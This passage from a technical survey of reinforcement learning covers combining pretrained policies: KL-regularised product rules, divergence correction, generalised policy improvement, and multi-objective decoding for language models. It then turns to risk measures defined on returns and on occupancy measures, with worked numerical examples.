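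Vitenko and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the coverage of the stored transitions, more than how the policies are combined. This is clearly right for a transition that nobody recorded, since no calculation on the stored data can show where it leads. The drop at $\gamma=0.99$ is weaker evidence, because the rule for adding values doesn't carry future rewards back through the transitions in the library. In a deterministic grid, planning over the combined records could find a route that starts in one policy's data and finishes in another's. Vitenko and colleagues give the equation for this but think it requires too much computation at scale.

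## Combining policies trained with an entropy or KL penalty

So far, every source policy has maximised only expected reward, which usually means it takes one action in each state with certainty. Developers often add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as is standard when tuning language models. This penalty keeps every source policy random, so an agent can combine the policies by multiplying their action probabilities.

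### The regularised objective

Start with a single choice. The agent picks an answer $y$ and receives a reward $r(y)$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, such as a language model before tuning. The regularised objective is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

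The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and the method is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

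Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal. For any other policy $\pi$, the objective is lower by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

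### The product rule

Suppose the source policies all used the same reference and the same $\beta$, and the target is a convex combination of their rewards, $r_T=\sum_i\alpha_ir_i$. Raise each source policy to the power of its weight and multiply:

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i\alpha_i}\,e^{\sum_i\alpha_ir_i(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_T(y)/\beta}.$$

Once normalised, this is the optimal policy for the target. The agent needs only the source policies and the weights, so it can apply the rule without knowing the source rewards.

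The product can differ greatly from a mixture with the same weights. Take two sources, three possible answers and equal weights:

| Answer | Source 1 | Source 2 | Mixture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.322 |

Before normalising, the product is $\sqrt{0.90\times0.01}\approx0.095$ for A, the same for B, and 0.09 for C. Dividing each value by their total, about 0.280, gives the last column. The compromise C has a probability of 0.32 under the product and 0.09 under the mixture.

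With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, rewards of $(4.5, 0, 2.2)$ and $(0, 4.5, 2.2)$ produce these two sources. The average rewards are 2.25 for A and B and 2.20 for C, so the optimum spreads its probability almost evenly. The mixture falls short of it by 0.15 on the regularised objective. But the mixture has a slightly higher expected reward, 2.245 against 2.234, because it gives less probability to C, which is marginally the worst answer, so the product's advantage here comes entirely from the penalty.

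The product can also earn more reward than the mixture. In the earlier three-cell example, cells A and B were each worth 0.5 on the target and cell C was worth 0.8. If the agent picks a cell directly, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.2$, each source chooses C 27% of the time. Their mixture therefore also chooses C 27% of the time and earns 0.58, while the product chooses C 69% of the time and earns 0.71.

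The rule requires the sources to share the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. If source 1 trained with half the penalty of source 2, its reward counts twice as much in the product, and the exponents have to correct for this. If the references differ, the product is optimal for a blend of them, which may not be a reference anyone wanted. The weights need not add up to 1 as long as the agent can also run the reference policy, which then gets the exponent $1-\sum_i\alpha_i$. If any source gives an answer zero probability, so does the product. When two deterministic sources choose different answers, every answer therefore gets zero probability, and the product is undefined as a policy.

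### Why soft values don't add over several steps

Over several steps, the agent pays the penalty in every state. The regularised, or "soft", action values of source $i$ satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_i(s,a)/\beta},$$

and the policy is $\pi_i(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s))/\beta}$. This is the one-step solution with $Q_i$ in place of the reward. Multiplying the source policies in each state therefore amounts to acting on the averaged values $\bar Q=\sum_i\alpha_iQ_i$.

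The trouble is that $\bar Q$ is not the target's action value. It assumes that the next state is worth $\sum_i\alpha_iV_i(s')$, as if the agent could follow every source there at once. The soft value that goes with $\bar Q$ in a state is lower:

$$\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\bar Q(s,a)/\beta}=\sum_i\alpha_iV_i(s)-D(s),\qquad D(s)=-\beta\log\sum_a\prod_i\pi_i(a\mid s)^{\alpha_i}.$$

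The term $D(s)$ measures how much the source policies disagree in state $s$. It is zero if they all act alike and infinite if they have no action in common.

Adding a decision before the three answers shows the effect. Going left leads to the choice between A, B and C, and going right ends the episode with a reward of 3 under both source rewards. There is no discounting, the reference is uniform and $\beta=1$. Going left is worth 3.51 under each source reward, because that value is computed for a policy that goes on to favour that source's best answer. Both source policies therefore go left 62% of the time, and so does their product. Under the target reward, going left is worth only 2.23, and the optimal policy goes left 32% of the time. The difference in value, 1.27, equals $D$ for the three answers.

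### The averaging bound

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, bound this error for two sources with equal weights, a uniform reference and $\beta=1$. They prove that

$$\bar Q(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_T(s,a)\ \ge\ \bar Q(s,a)-C(s,a),$$

where $C$ solves

$$C(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D(s')+\max_{a'}C(s',a')\Big].$$

This is a Bellman equation with disagreement in place of reward, so $C$ is the most disagreement any policy could encounter later. The published lemma has $2D$ where its proof gives $D$, which makes it looser but still true. A second theorem bounds the loss of the product policy by the expected discounted sum of $C$ along that policy's path. In the example, the bound is $0.62\times1.27\approx0.79$, while the true loss is 0.20.

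Deterministic policies that differ have infinite disagreement, so the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that such policies are poorly suited to composition, but combining them still worked fairly well in their own simulated experiment. A robot arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal or vertical position, and the learned policies were then combined to push it to a point. Over three target points, the combined maximum-entropy policies missed by 0.09 to 0.15 on average, about the same as policies trained for the points directly. Policies from DDPG, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, missed by 0.09 to 0.19 when combined in the same way.

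In 2018, the team also combined two policies on a real Sawyer robot arm, one for stacking Lego blocks and one for avoiding an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy succeeded in three of ten trials, the avoidance policy in none, and the combined policy in all ten. To draw actions from the combined values, the team had to train a new sampling network, but only on stored data.

### Divergence correction

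*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* removes the error instead of bounding it. For a target $r_T=b\,r_1+(1-b)\,r_2$, the exact soft values are

$$Q^*_T(s,a)=b\,Q_1(s,a)+(1-b)\,Q_2(s,a)-C_b(s,a),$$

$$C_b(s,a)=-\beta\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'\mid s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a'\mid s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C_b(s',a')/\beta}\Big].$$

The earlier bound replaced all later corrections with their maximum. This equation keeps a separate correction for each action, so the agent can steer towards states where the sources agree. In the left-right example, $C_{1/2}$ is 1.27 for going left and 0 for going right, which restores the optimal 32%.

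The paper also extends GPI to maximum-entropy policies. The agent acts on the highest soft value that any source has on the target, and its regularised value is at least that of every source. GPI therefore relies on an underestimate of the optimal value, and the product on an overestimate. Three tasks on an $8\times8$ grid show how each can fail:

- One source policy goes left and the other goes right. GPI commits to one side, while the product hesitates between them.
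- One goes left and the other goes up. The product does both at once, while GPI doesn't do so consistently.
- Each source has its own reward in one corner, and both share a smaller reward in the opposite corner. The shared corner is best for the combined reward, but GPI and the product both miss it.

The corrected values gave the optimal policy in all three. In the same 2018 paper's continuous tasks with the third kind of reward, the correction also brought a point mass, a jointed arm and a four-legged "ant" to the shared region. GPI also brought the ant there, but usually not the point mass or the arm.

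The agent has to learn the correction before using it. The paper trains one network for each pair of sources, with $b$ as an input, on the experience that trained the sources. Any weighting of the pair then needs no further training. Nemecek and Parr object that learning the correction may be no easier than learning the new action values directly, and that it gets harder with more than two sources. Their own upper bound on the optimal value for unregularised convex combinations needs no correction, but it doesn't give the optimal value itself.

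A shortcut is to learn the correction only at $b=1/2$ and multiply it by $4b(1-b)$ for other weights, a formula suggested by Gaussian policies. For the three answers at $b=0.25$, this gives 0.96, while the exact disagreement is 0.88. The shortcut worked almost as well as the full correction except with the point mass, where it needed GPI's value as a lower limit.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend the correction to targets that are any function of the source rewards. They start from a solved task with reward $r_1$. The agent can treat that task's optimal policy $\pi_1$ as the new reference policy and solve a second task whose reward is only the shift $r_T-r_1$. The second task's optimal policy is also optimal for $r_T$ with the original reference, and the two tasks' soft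 values sum to the target's. The agent can learn the second task from old data with relabelled rewards, but this is still a full learning problem.

They also show that potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the regularised optimal policy unchanged. Without a penalty, a source policy is optimal for every reward in a cone, but with one, even doubling the reward changes the optimal policy unless the penalty coefficient $\beta$ doubles too.

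### Language models: whole responses and single tokens

If we treat a language model's complete response as a single action, the one-step derivation applies and the product rule is exact. However, computing the normalising constant requires a sum over every possible response.

Multiplying the next-token probabilities and normalising at every token avoids that sum but changes the result. The normalising constant is small where the models disagree, so dividing by it restores probability that the whole-response product removes. If the left-right example is treated as a text of one or two tokens, the exact product over whole responses starts with "left" 32% of the time, while the token-by-token product does so 62% of the time.

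Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the token-level rule in a method called MOD. At each position, MOD picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. They prove that, among all responses whose target reward reaches a certain threshold, the complete response with the highest product has the highest probability under the reference policy. The user can't choose the threshold, and the theorem doesn't cover the token-by-token search. In the example, that search goes left and then picks A or B, for a target reward of 2.25, while the best complete response is to go right, for a reward of 3.

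MOD needs one model per objective, all with the same tokenizer, and runs them all at once. The main alternative that avoids retraining, "rewarded soups", averages the models' parameters, so the models must share an architecture and a starting point. In their 2024 experiments, Shi and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the three objectives weighted equally, the overall reward was 12.8% higher with MOD than with parameter averaging. A model retrained on the combined reward balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did.

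Another experiment combined three models from the Tülu family. The best weighting cut toxicity on one test to nearly zero and improved three coding and reasoning scores by 7.9% to 33.3%. The models differed in size and training method, so they did not share a reference policy and the theorem did not apply. The result is encouraging for practice, although these figures are for the best of several weightings.

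### Switching models at every token

Collab, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, handles targets that are not a known combination of the source rewards. It needs a reward model for the target while it writes. At each position it does the following:

1. Each model proposes its ten most likely next tokens.
2. For each proposal, Collab estimates the target reward that the response would earn if the same model wrote the rest.
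3. It subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence between that model's next-token probabilities and the reference's.
4. It writes the token with the highest result and starts again at the next position.

Collab applies GPI with a KL penalty, restricted to tokens to which at least one model assigns high probability. With two models, it has to estimate long-term rewards for up to 20 tokens at every position. Chehade and colleagues try a related rule, with a risk penalty, on language models.

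The guarantee limits the loss on the target to

$$\min_j\big[\delta_j+\beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the largest difference between the target reward and source reward $j$ over complete responses, and $\rho^*$ and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ are the response distributions of the optimal and reference policies. It assumes that each model is optimal for its own reward. As stated, the bound is too small. Suppose there is one source, the penalties are negligible, and after the first token a response can continue in three ways:

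| Continuation | Source reward | Target reward |
|---|---|---|
| left, then x | 0.5 | 1 |
| left, then y | 0.6 | 0 |
| right | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The source policy goes left and writes y. Collab therefore values "left" at 0 and "right" at 0.1, goes right, and loses 0.9. The largest reward difference is 0.6, so the bound is barely above 0.6, which is less than the loss. The three-part split behind the standard GPI bound counts the difference twice, giving 1.2, which does cover the loss. A limit on the loss also doesn't show that Collab beats its best source, although the paper suggests it does.

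The 2025 experiments used seven set-ups with openly available models, four on question answering and dialogue and three on helpful and harmless replies. Collab's average target reward was up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier decoding method, although this ratio depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts, and Collab won or tied in 50% to 73.75% of comparisons, so it lost half of them in its weakest set-up. The lowest and highest figures both came from the comparison with best-of-N sampling, which generates complete responses from each model and keeps the one with the highest target reward. Switching between two similar models gave poor results, and adding more diverse models raised the reward.

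### Choosing a source policy to learn from

If there is time for some further training, a source policy can supply the first data. It is useful for this only if it sometimes produces the answers that the optimal policy favours. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure this with the coverage coefficient

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi)=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi(y)},$$

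averaged over prompts. It equals 1 if $\pi=\pi^*$ and is large if $\pi$ rarely gives answers that $\pi^*$ gives often. For the three answers, with the product as the optimum, the coefficient is 12.8 for either source and 1.7 for the even mixture. The mixture also has the higher regularised value, losing 0.15 where each source loses 0.73.

They prove that value and coverage are linked in general. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and no policy under consideration departs further from the reference than such rewards could justify, then

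$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi)\ \le\ 1+\kappa\,\frac{J^*-J(\pi)}{\beta},$$

where $J$ is the regularised value, $J^*$ is its maximum, and $\kappa$ is of order $e^{2R/\beta}$. The reason lies in the one-step formula for the loss. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so a policy with a small loss has probabilities close to those of $\pi^*$. The limit on departures from the reference caps the ratio $\pi^*/\pi$ at $e^{2R/\beta}$, so no answer can contribute an unlimited amount to the coefficient.

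Without the penalty, this link does not hold. A deterministic policy that always gives the second-best answer may lose almost no reward, but it never tries the best answer, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. The bound is also very loose. For either source in the three-answer example, it allows a coefficient of about 5,900, while the actual value is 12.8. The bound supports choosing sources by value, but it is too loose to predict how much data the agent will need.

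Huang and colleagues build on this idea in Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), a training method for an agent that learns the target reward from human comparisons between answers. The agent has several imperfect reward models but no indication of which is best. It spends part of its time on ordinary online learning and the rest collecting data with whichever candidate policy has the highest estimated value. The candidates are the optimal policies for the imperfect rewards and a policy distilled from all the data so far. The estimate for each optimal policy includes a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that policy more often, while the estimate for the distilled policy is deliberately conservative.

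After enough steps $T$, the total loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the optimal policy and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The constants grow exponentially with $R$.

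For experiments, they replaced the value estimates with win rates against the current policy, which are cheaper to measure. A very low win rate rules out good coverage, but a high one doesn't prove it. They trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles, and a larger reward model stood in for the human judges. The four sources were two text-similarity scores and two larger T5 models. The table gives TPO's win rate after each round of training, averaged over three runs:

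| Round | Against no transfer | Against the worst source only | Against the best source only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

TPO roughly matched the best source, which was not identified in advance, but it beat training without transfer by only a few percentage points. By the third round, the current policy was better than the sources, and TPO went back to ordinary online learning.

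## Measuring risk on returns and on occupancies

The guarantees for mixtures and GPI concern expected return, which doesn't show how much individual episodes differ or how close the agent comes to danger. Return risk describes the variation between episodes, using the distribution of an episode's total reward. Occupancy risk describes how close the agent comes to danger and is computed from the occupancy measure alone. A policy can have low return risk but high occupancy risk, or the reverse.

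### Policies with the same occupancy and different returns

Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent reaches the same second state whatever it does first. At each step, action $a$ pays $+1$ and action $b$ pays $-1$, with no discounting. Unlike in the earlier two-step example, the second state does not record the first action. The following three policies all choose each action half the time in each state:

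| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Mean of the worst half (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of "always $a$" and "always $b$" | 2 or −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| A fresh 50/50 choice at each step | 2, 0 or −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Even mixture of "$a$ then $b$" and "$b$ then $a$" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two policies have identical occupancy measures, so no formula that uses only the occupancy measure can give the variance or CVaR of the return. Normalising the first policy's occupancy in each state gives the second policy. This conversion preserves expected return, but here it halves the variance.

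The occupancy measure does determine the return distribution if the state records the whole episode so far, as it does for language models. Adding only the reward collected so far to the state also works, because the occupancy of the final step then gives the probability of each possible return, but the state space may become much larger.

For a mixture, the agent only needs the return distribution of each source, because the mixture's distribution is their weighted average. If $J_\alpha$ is the mixture's expected return, its variance is

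$$\mathrm{Var}_\alpha=\sum_i\alpha_i\mathrm{Var}_i+\sum_i\alpha_i(J_i-J_\alpha)^2 .$$

The second term comes from drawing the source at random. In the first row of the table, it accounts for the entire variance of 4. Since it can't be negative, a mixture's variance is never below that of its least variable source. Mixing can't improve on the best source's CVaR either, because the worst 10% of the mixture's episodes are, on average, at least as bad as the worst 10% from each source pooled together.

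### Average behaviour and single runs

A related problem affects objectives that are curved functions of the occupancy measure, such as entropy. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, compare two versions of such an objective $F$. The usual version is $F(d^\pi)$, which first averages behaviour over infinitely many episodes and then applies $F$. An agent that runs only $n$ episodes produces a random record of visits $d_n$, so its expected score is $\mathbb{E}[F(d_n)]$. The two agree when $F$ is linear. For a convex $F$, Jensen's inequality gives

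$$F(d^\pi)=F\big(\mathbb{E}[d_n]\big)\le\mathbb{E}\big[F(d_n)\big],$$

and for a concave $F$ the inequality is reversed.

The two versions are equivalent for ordinary rewards and linear limits on average costs, but they generally differ for entropy, CVaR and closeness to an expert's behaviour. In the two-step example, with an even mixture of routes aa and bb, the expected entropy of the actual record is 1 bit after one episode, 1.5 bits after two and about 1.92 bits after ten. With more episodes, it approaches the 2 bits calculated earlier.

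Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the infinite version when the agent will run only $n$ episodes. Suppose $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the total absolute change in the shares of time, a property called Lipschitz continuity. With $T$ steps per episode, $S$ states and confidence $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its constants are large. For $L=1$, ten steps, 25 states, 100 episodes and 95% confidence, the bound is about 73, although such an objective can't vary by more than 2. Bringing the bound down to 2 would take about 134,000 episodes. The theorem also excludes entropy, whose slope is unbounded as a share of time approaches zero. The underlying concern still applies to a robot or a trading strategy that runs only once, since a good average over hypothetical runs may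 be a poor guide to the actual run.

### Risk-aware successor features

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, extend GPI to return risk. In place of the expected return, they maximise the entropic utility of the return $G$,

$$U_\beta[G]=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac\beta2\mathrm{Var}[G].$$

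Here $\beta$ sets the agent's attitude to risk and is unrelated to the KL penalty in the previous section. The agent avoids risk when $\beta$ is negative and seeks it when $\beta$ is positive. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the risk measure approaches the expected return.

Entropic utility suits GPI because it can be computed one step at a time. Without discounting, a policy's utilities satisfy

$$Q_\beta^\pi(s,a)=U_\beta\big[r(s,a)+Q_\beta^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

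where the randomness comes from the next state $s'$. This is a Bellman equation with $U_\beta$ in place of the expectation. Raising every possible outcome never lowers the utility, and adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the utility. With these two properties, the GPI proof works almost unchanged.

A $5\times5$ grid shows why the agent must include risk when it evaluates its source policies on the target task. A fifth of the agent's moves are random. Two types of trap end the episode, with penalties of 20 and 20 in one source task, 0 and 0 in the other, and 20 and 0 in the target. Each source policy maximises entropic utility with $\beta=-0.1$ on its own task. GPI finds the optimal risk-averse route for the target, which combines both sources, when it compares their utilities but not when it compares their expected returns.

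To evaluate sources on a new reward quickly, the agent stores more than successor features. Let $\Psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the random vector of feature totals in one episode, whose mean is $\psi^\pi(s,a)$. The agent also stores its covariance matrix $\Sigma^\pi(s,a)$, which records how much each total varies and how the totals vary together. Since the return is $\Psi^\pi\cdot w$, its variance is $w^\top\Sigma^\pi w$. GPI then uses

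$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\Big[\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_T+\frac\beta2\,w_T^\top\Sigma^{\pi_i}(s,a)\,w_T\Big].$$

With $k$ features, the matrix adds $k(k+1)/2$ numbers per state-action pair, or 91 for 13 features. The agent can learn it from the errors of the successor-feature predictions. If $\delta=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\psi^\pi(s',a')-\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the error on one transition, then

$$\Sigma^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top+\gamma^2\Sigma^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

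The paper's pseudocode and its description of the robot-arm experiment omit the factor 1/2, and the pseudocode also reverses the sign. The values of $\beta$ reported for the experiments may therefore represent twice as much risk aversion as they would in the formula.

### The guarantee and the mean-variance approximation

GPI's two earlier guarantees for expected return also hold for entropic utility. If every stored utility is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, GPI's utility is at least that of the best source policy minus the same $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If every source policy also maximises the same entropic utility on its own reward, the standard bound on GPI's shortfall from the optimum holds with that term added. A library trained for expected return alone has only the first guarantee.

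The weak point is $\varepsilon$, which includes the error of the mean-variance approximation. Suppose chance in the environment gives a source policy a return of 2 or −2 with equal probability. At $\beta=-0.1$, the exact utility is −0.199 and the approximation gives −0.2. At $\beta=-2$, the exact utility is about −1.65 and the approximation gives −4, which is below the worst possible return of −2. Learning the variance more accurately doesn't reduce this error.

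An agent using the approximation can even reject an action that is never worse than the alternative, because variance also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. For example, an agent may have to choose between a certain return of 0 and an equal chance of 0 or 10. At $\beta=-1$, the exact utility of the gamble is about 0.69, but the approximation gives $5-12.5=-7.5$, so the agent takes the certain 0.

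Discounting makes later rewards smaller, so they contribute less risk, and the best policy depends on how much discounting has already taken place. Gimelfarb and colleagues use policies without this dependence and include the resulting error in $\varepsilon$.

### Experiments with risk-aware successor features

The 2021 experiments began with a version of Barreto and colleagues' four-room tasks with 18 objects, 128 tasks and traps in some cells. The traps triggered with probability 5% per step, carried a penalty of 2 and ended the episode. With $\beta=-2$, the risk-aware agent earned less reward than the risk-neutral agent, but it failed less often as the tasks progressed, while the risk-neutral agent failed slightly more often. Moving $\beta$ from 0 to −4 reduced total reward by about 25%. The same change in the risk parameter of a risk-aware method that reuses whole policies reduced that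 method's total reward by about 75%.

Both agents kept learning during those tasks, so a better test of transfer used 27 new combinations of object rewards after training. The risk-aware agent almost always avoided the two rooms with traps, while the risk-neutral one often entered them.

The second experiment used the simulated robot arm again, with four target positions for training and eight new ones for testing. Some targets lay inside circles of radius 0.06, where each step had a 3.5% chance of a penalty of 3, or an expected penalty of 0.105 per step. Waiting at the edge of a circle instead of its centre reduced the reward by 0.24 per step. Entering therefore gave the higher expected return, and the risk-neutral agent entered. The risk-aware agent usually waited near the edge and had considerably fewer failures on the new targets.

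Learning the covariance matrix with neural networks did not work well, because errors in the predicted mean carried over into the variance. The team instead learned a histogram for each feature's total and treated the features as independent. Assuming independence can misjudge risk when features vary together. If two features each have weight 1 and variance 1 and always rise and fall together, the return has variance 4, but assuming independence gives 2.

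The arm also needed four networks, so a run took 28 to 36 hours, compared with six to eight for a single network given the target position as input. At most levels of risk aversion, the single network failed slightly less often, partly because it didn't reliably reach some of the new targets.

### Storing the whole distribution

CVaR depends on the tail of the return distribution, which the mean and variance don't determine. An agent that follows one source policy for the whole episode can estimate CVaR by storing the feature totals of many episodes. When new reward weights $w_T$ arrive, it takes the dot product of each stored vector with $w_T$ to get a sample of returns under the new reward. With 1,000 episodes, the average of the lowest 50 returns estimates the mean of the worst 5%.

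To compare actions in every state, the agent needs the distribution of $\Psi^\pi(s,a)$ for every state-action pair. This distribution satisfies

$$\Psi^\pi(s,a)\overset{D}{=}\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\Psi^\pi(s',a'),$$

where $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. With one-hot features, $\Psi^\pi$ is the random list of discounted visits in one episode, and its distribution is a distributional successor representation. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues developed a version called the distributional successor measure in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024). Once the agent has learned it, the agent can evaluate the return risk of that policy for a new reward without more training.

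In the example at the start of this section, the mixture of "always $a$" and "always $b$" gives counts of $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$, while the alternating mixture always gives $(1,1)$. Successor features store $(1,1)$ for both. The full distributions of counts distinguish the two mixtures and show that risk depends on the reward. With weights $(1,-1)$, the first mixture's return has variance 4, but with weights $(1,1)$, every episode returns 2.

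Even exact distributions don't extend the GPI guarantee to CVaR. Suppose a coin toss ends the episode with a reward of 10 or leads to state $B$. In $B$, action $x$ pays 0 and action $y$ pays 3 or −2 with equal probability. The only source policy takes $y$. Measure risk by the mean of the worst half of outcomes:

| | Judged from $B$ | Judged from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Take $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Take $y$ | −2 | 0.5 |

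Measured from the start, the worst half of episodes are those that reach $B$, where $y$ earns 0.5 on average. Once in $B$, the agent considers only the worse half of the remaining outcomes, so GPI switches to $x$. GPI's CVaR from the start is then 0, lower than the 0.5 of $y$, the source policy it was meant to improve on. An agent that evaluates each source policy from the start and follows the best one to the end avoids this failure.

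### Risks defined on occupancies

Because of the same difficulty, *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) defines risk on the occupancy measure instead and calls it "caution". The agent maximises expected return minus $c\,\rho(d)$ over all vectors $d$ that satisfy the flow equations, where $\rho$ is a risk function and $c$ is its weight. When $\rho$ is convex, this is a convex optimisation problem, which avoids the conflict between choices judged at different times.

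Let $h(d)$ be the share of time in a hazard and $\tau$ the highest share allowed. The main examples are as follows, with sums over all state-action pairs:

| Occupancy risk | Formula | Convex? | Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard barrier | $-\log(\tau-h(d))$ | Yes | No |
| Largest exposure to any of several hazards | $\max_j h_j(d)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Per-step reward variance | $\sum d\,r^2-\big(\sum d\,r\big)^2$ | No | Yes, if rewards are bounded |
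| KL divergence from a reference | $\sum d\log(d/d_{\text{ref}})$ | Yes | Only if all entries stay above a positive minimum |

If a risk measure is convex, the risk of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its sources' risks. Per-step variance is concave, so a mixture's variance is at least the weighted average of its sources' variances. For example, "always $a$" and "always $b$" each have a per-step variance of 0, but their even mixture has a per-step variance of 1. If rewards are random, the variance formula uses the expected square of the reward in place of $r^2$.

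The Lipschitz property limits how much an error in the estimated occupancy can change the risk. The barrier lacks this property because its slope with respect to the hazard share $h$ is $1/(\tau-h)$, which grows without bound as $h$ approaches the limit $\tau$. With a limit of 10%, the slope is 20 when the agent spends 5% of its time in the hazard, 100 at 9% and 1,000 at 9.9%. At 10% the risk is infinite, but if the share is estimated at 9%, the estimated risk is only 4.6. A safety margin restores the property within the source hull, because if every source policy stays at least $\eta$ below the limit, every mixture does too, and the slope is at most $1/\eta$.

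Zhang and colleagues assume a bounded slope in their convergence proof, so the proof doesn't cover the barrier all the way to its limit. The number of samples in their theorem grows with $(1+2c\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the bound on the slope. At $c=1$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 100 multiplies that number by almost 4,500.

KL divergence is infinite if the policy visits a state-action pair that the reference never visits. Even if the reference visits every pair, the slope of the divergence is unbounded as the policy's share of time on one of them approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring every occupancy entry to exceed a small number such as $10^{-15}$. Deterministic policies don't meet this condition, because they never take some actions.

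This KL divergence also differs from the penalty used to tune language models, which compares action probabilities along the agent's path. Two policies can choose almost the same actions in most states and still spend their time in different places if one rare choice leads to a separate part of the environment.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found in experiments on a $10\times10$ grid that penalising per-step variance gave a similar average return to ordinary training. Returns also varied less across 100 simulated episodes, although the formula doesn't guarantee this. In another test, they used a KL penalty with a reference from an agent that had learned to avoid an area with a reward of −5. The new task set that reward to 0 and also changed the dynamics, but the penalty still led the new agent to avoid the area.

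Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to the occupancy measure, building on work by Bonetti and colleagues. For the worst share $q$ of discounted time, it equals

$$\max_t\Big[t-\frac1q\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\max\{t-r(s,a),0\}\Big].$$

This is the CVaR of a single reward at a random step, with the step drawn according to the discount. An agent that has stored its source policies' occupancy measures can compute it for any new reward. It is not the CVaR of the return. For all three policies at the start of this section, the mean reward over the worst half of steps is −1, but the mean return over the worst half of episodes is −2, −1 and 0 respectively.

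Lee and colleagues use the measure to train new policies under risk limits, not to reuse stored ones. They point out that with a small $q$, the measure responds to very low rewards far in the future, even though discounting almost removes those rewards from the return.

### What each kind of risk misses

If the environment and the policy are deterministic, every episode from a given start has the same return, so the return variance is zero, and CVaR and entropic utility both equal that return. A robot that walks along a ledge without ever slipping in simulation therefore has no return risk, however narrow the ledge is. The expected return reflects the hazard if the target reward penalizes being on the ledge. Otherwise, no measure based only on returns can detect it, but the occupancy measure still shows how long the robot spends there.

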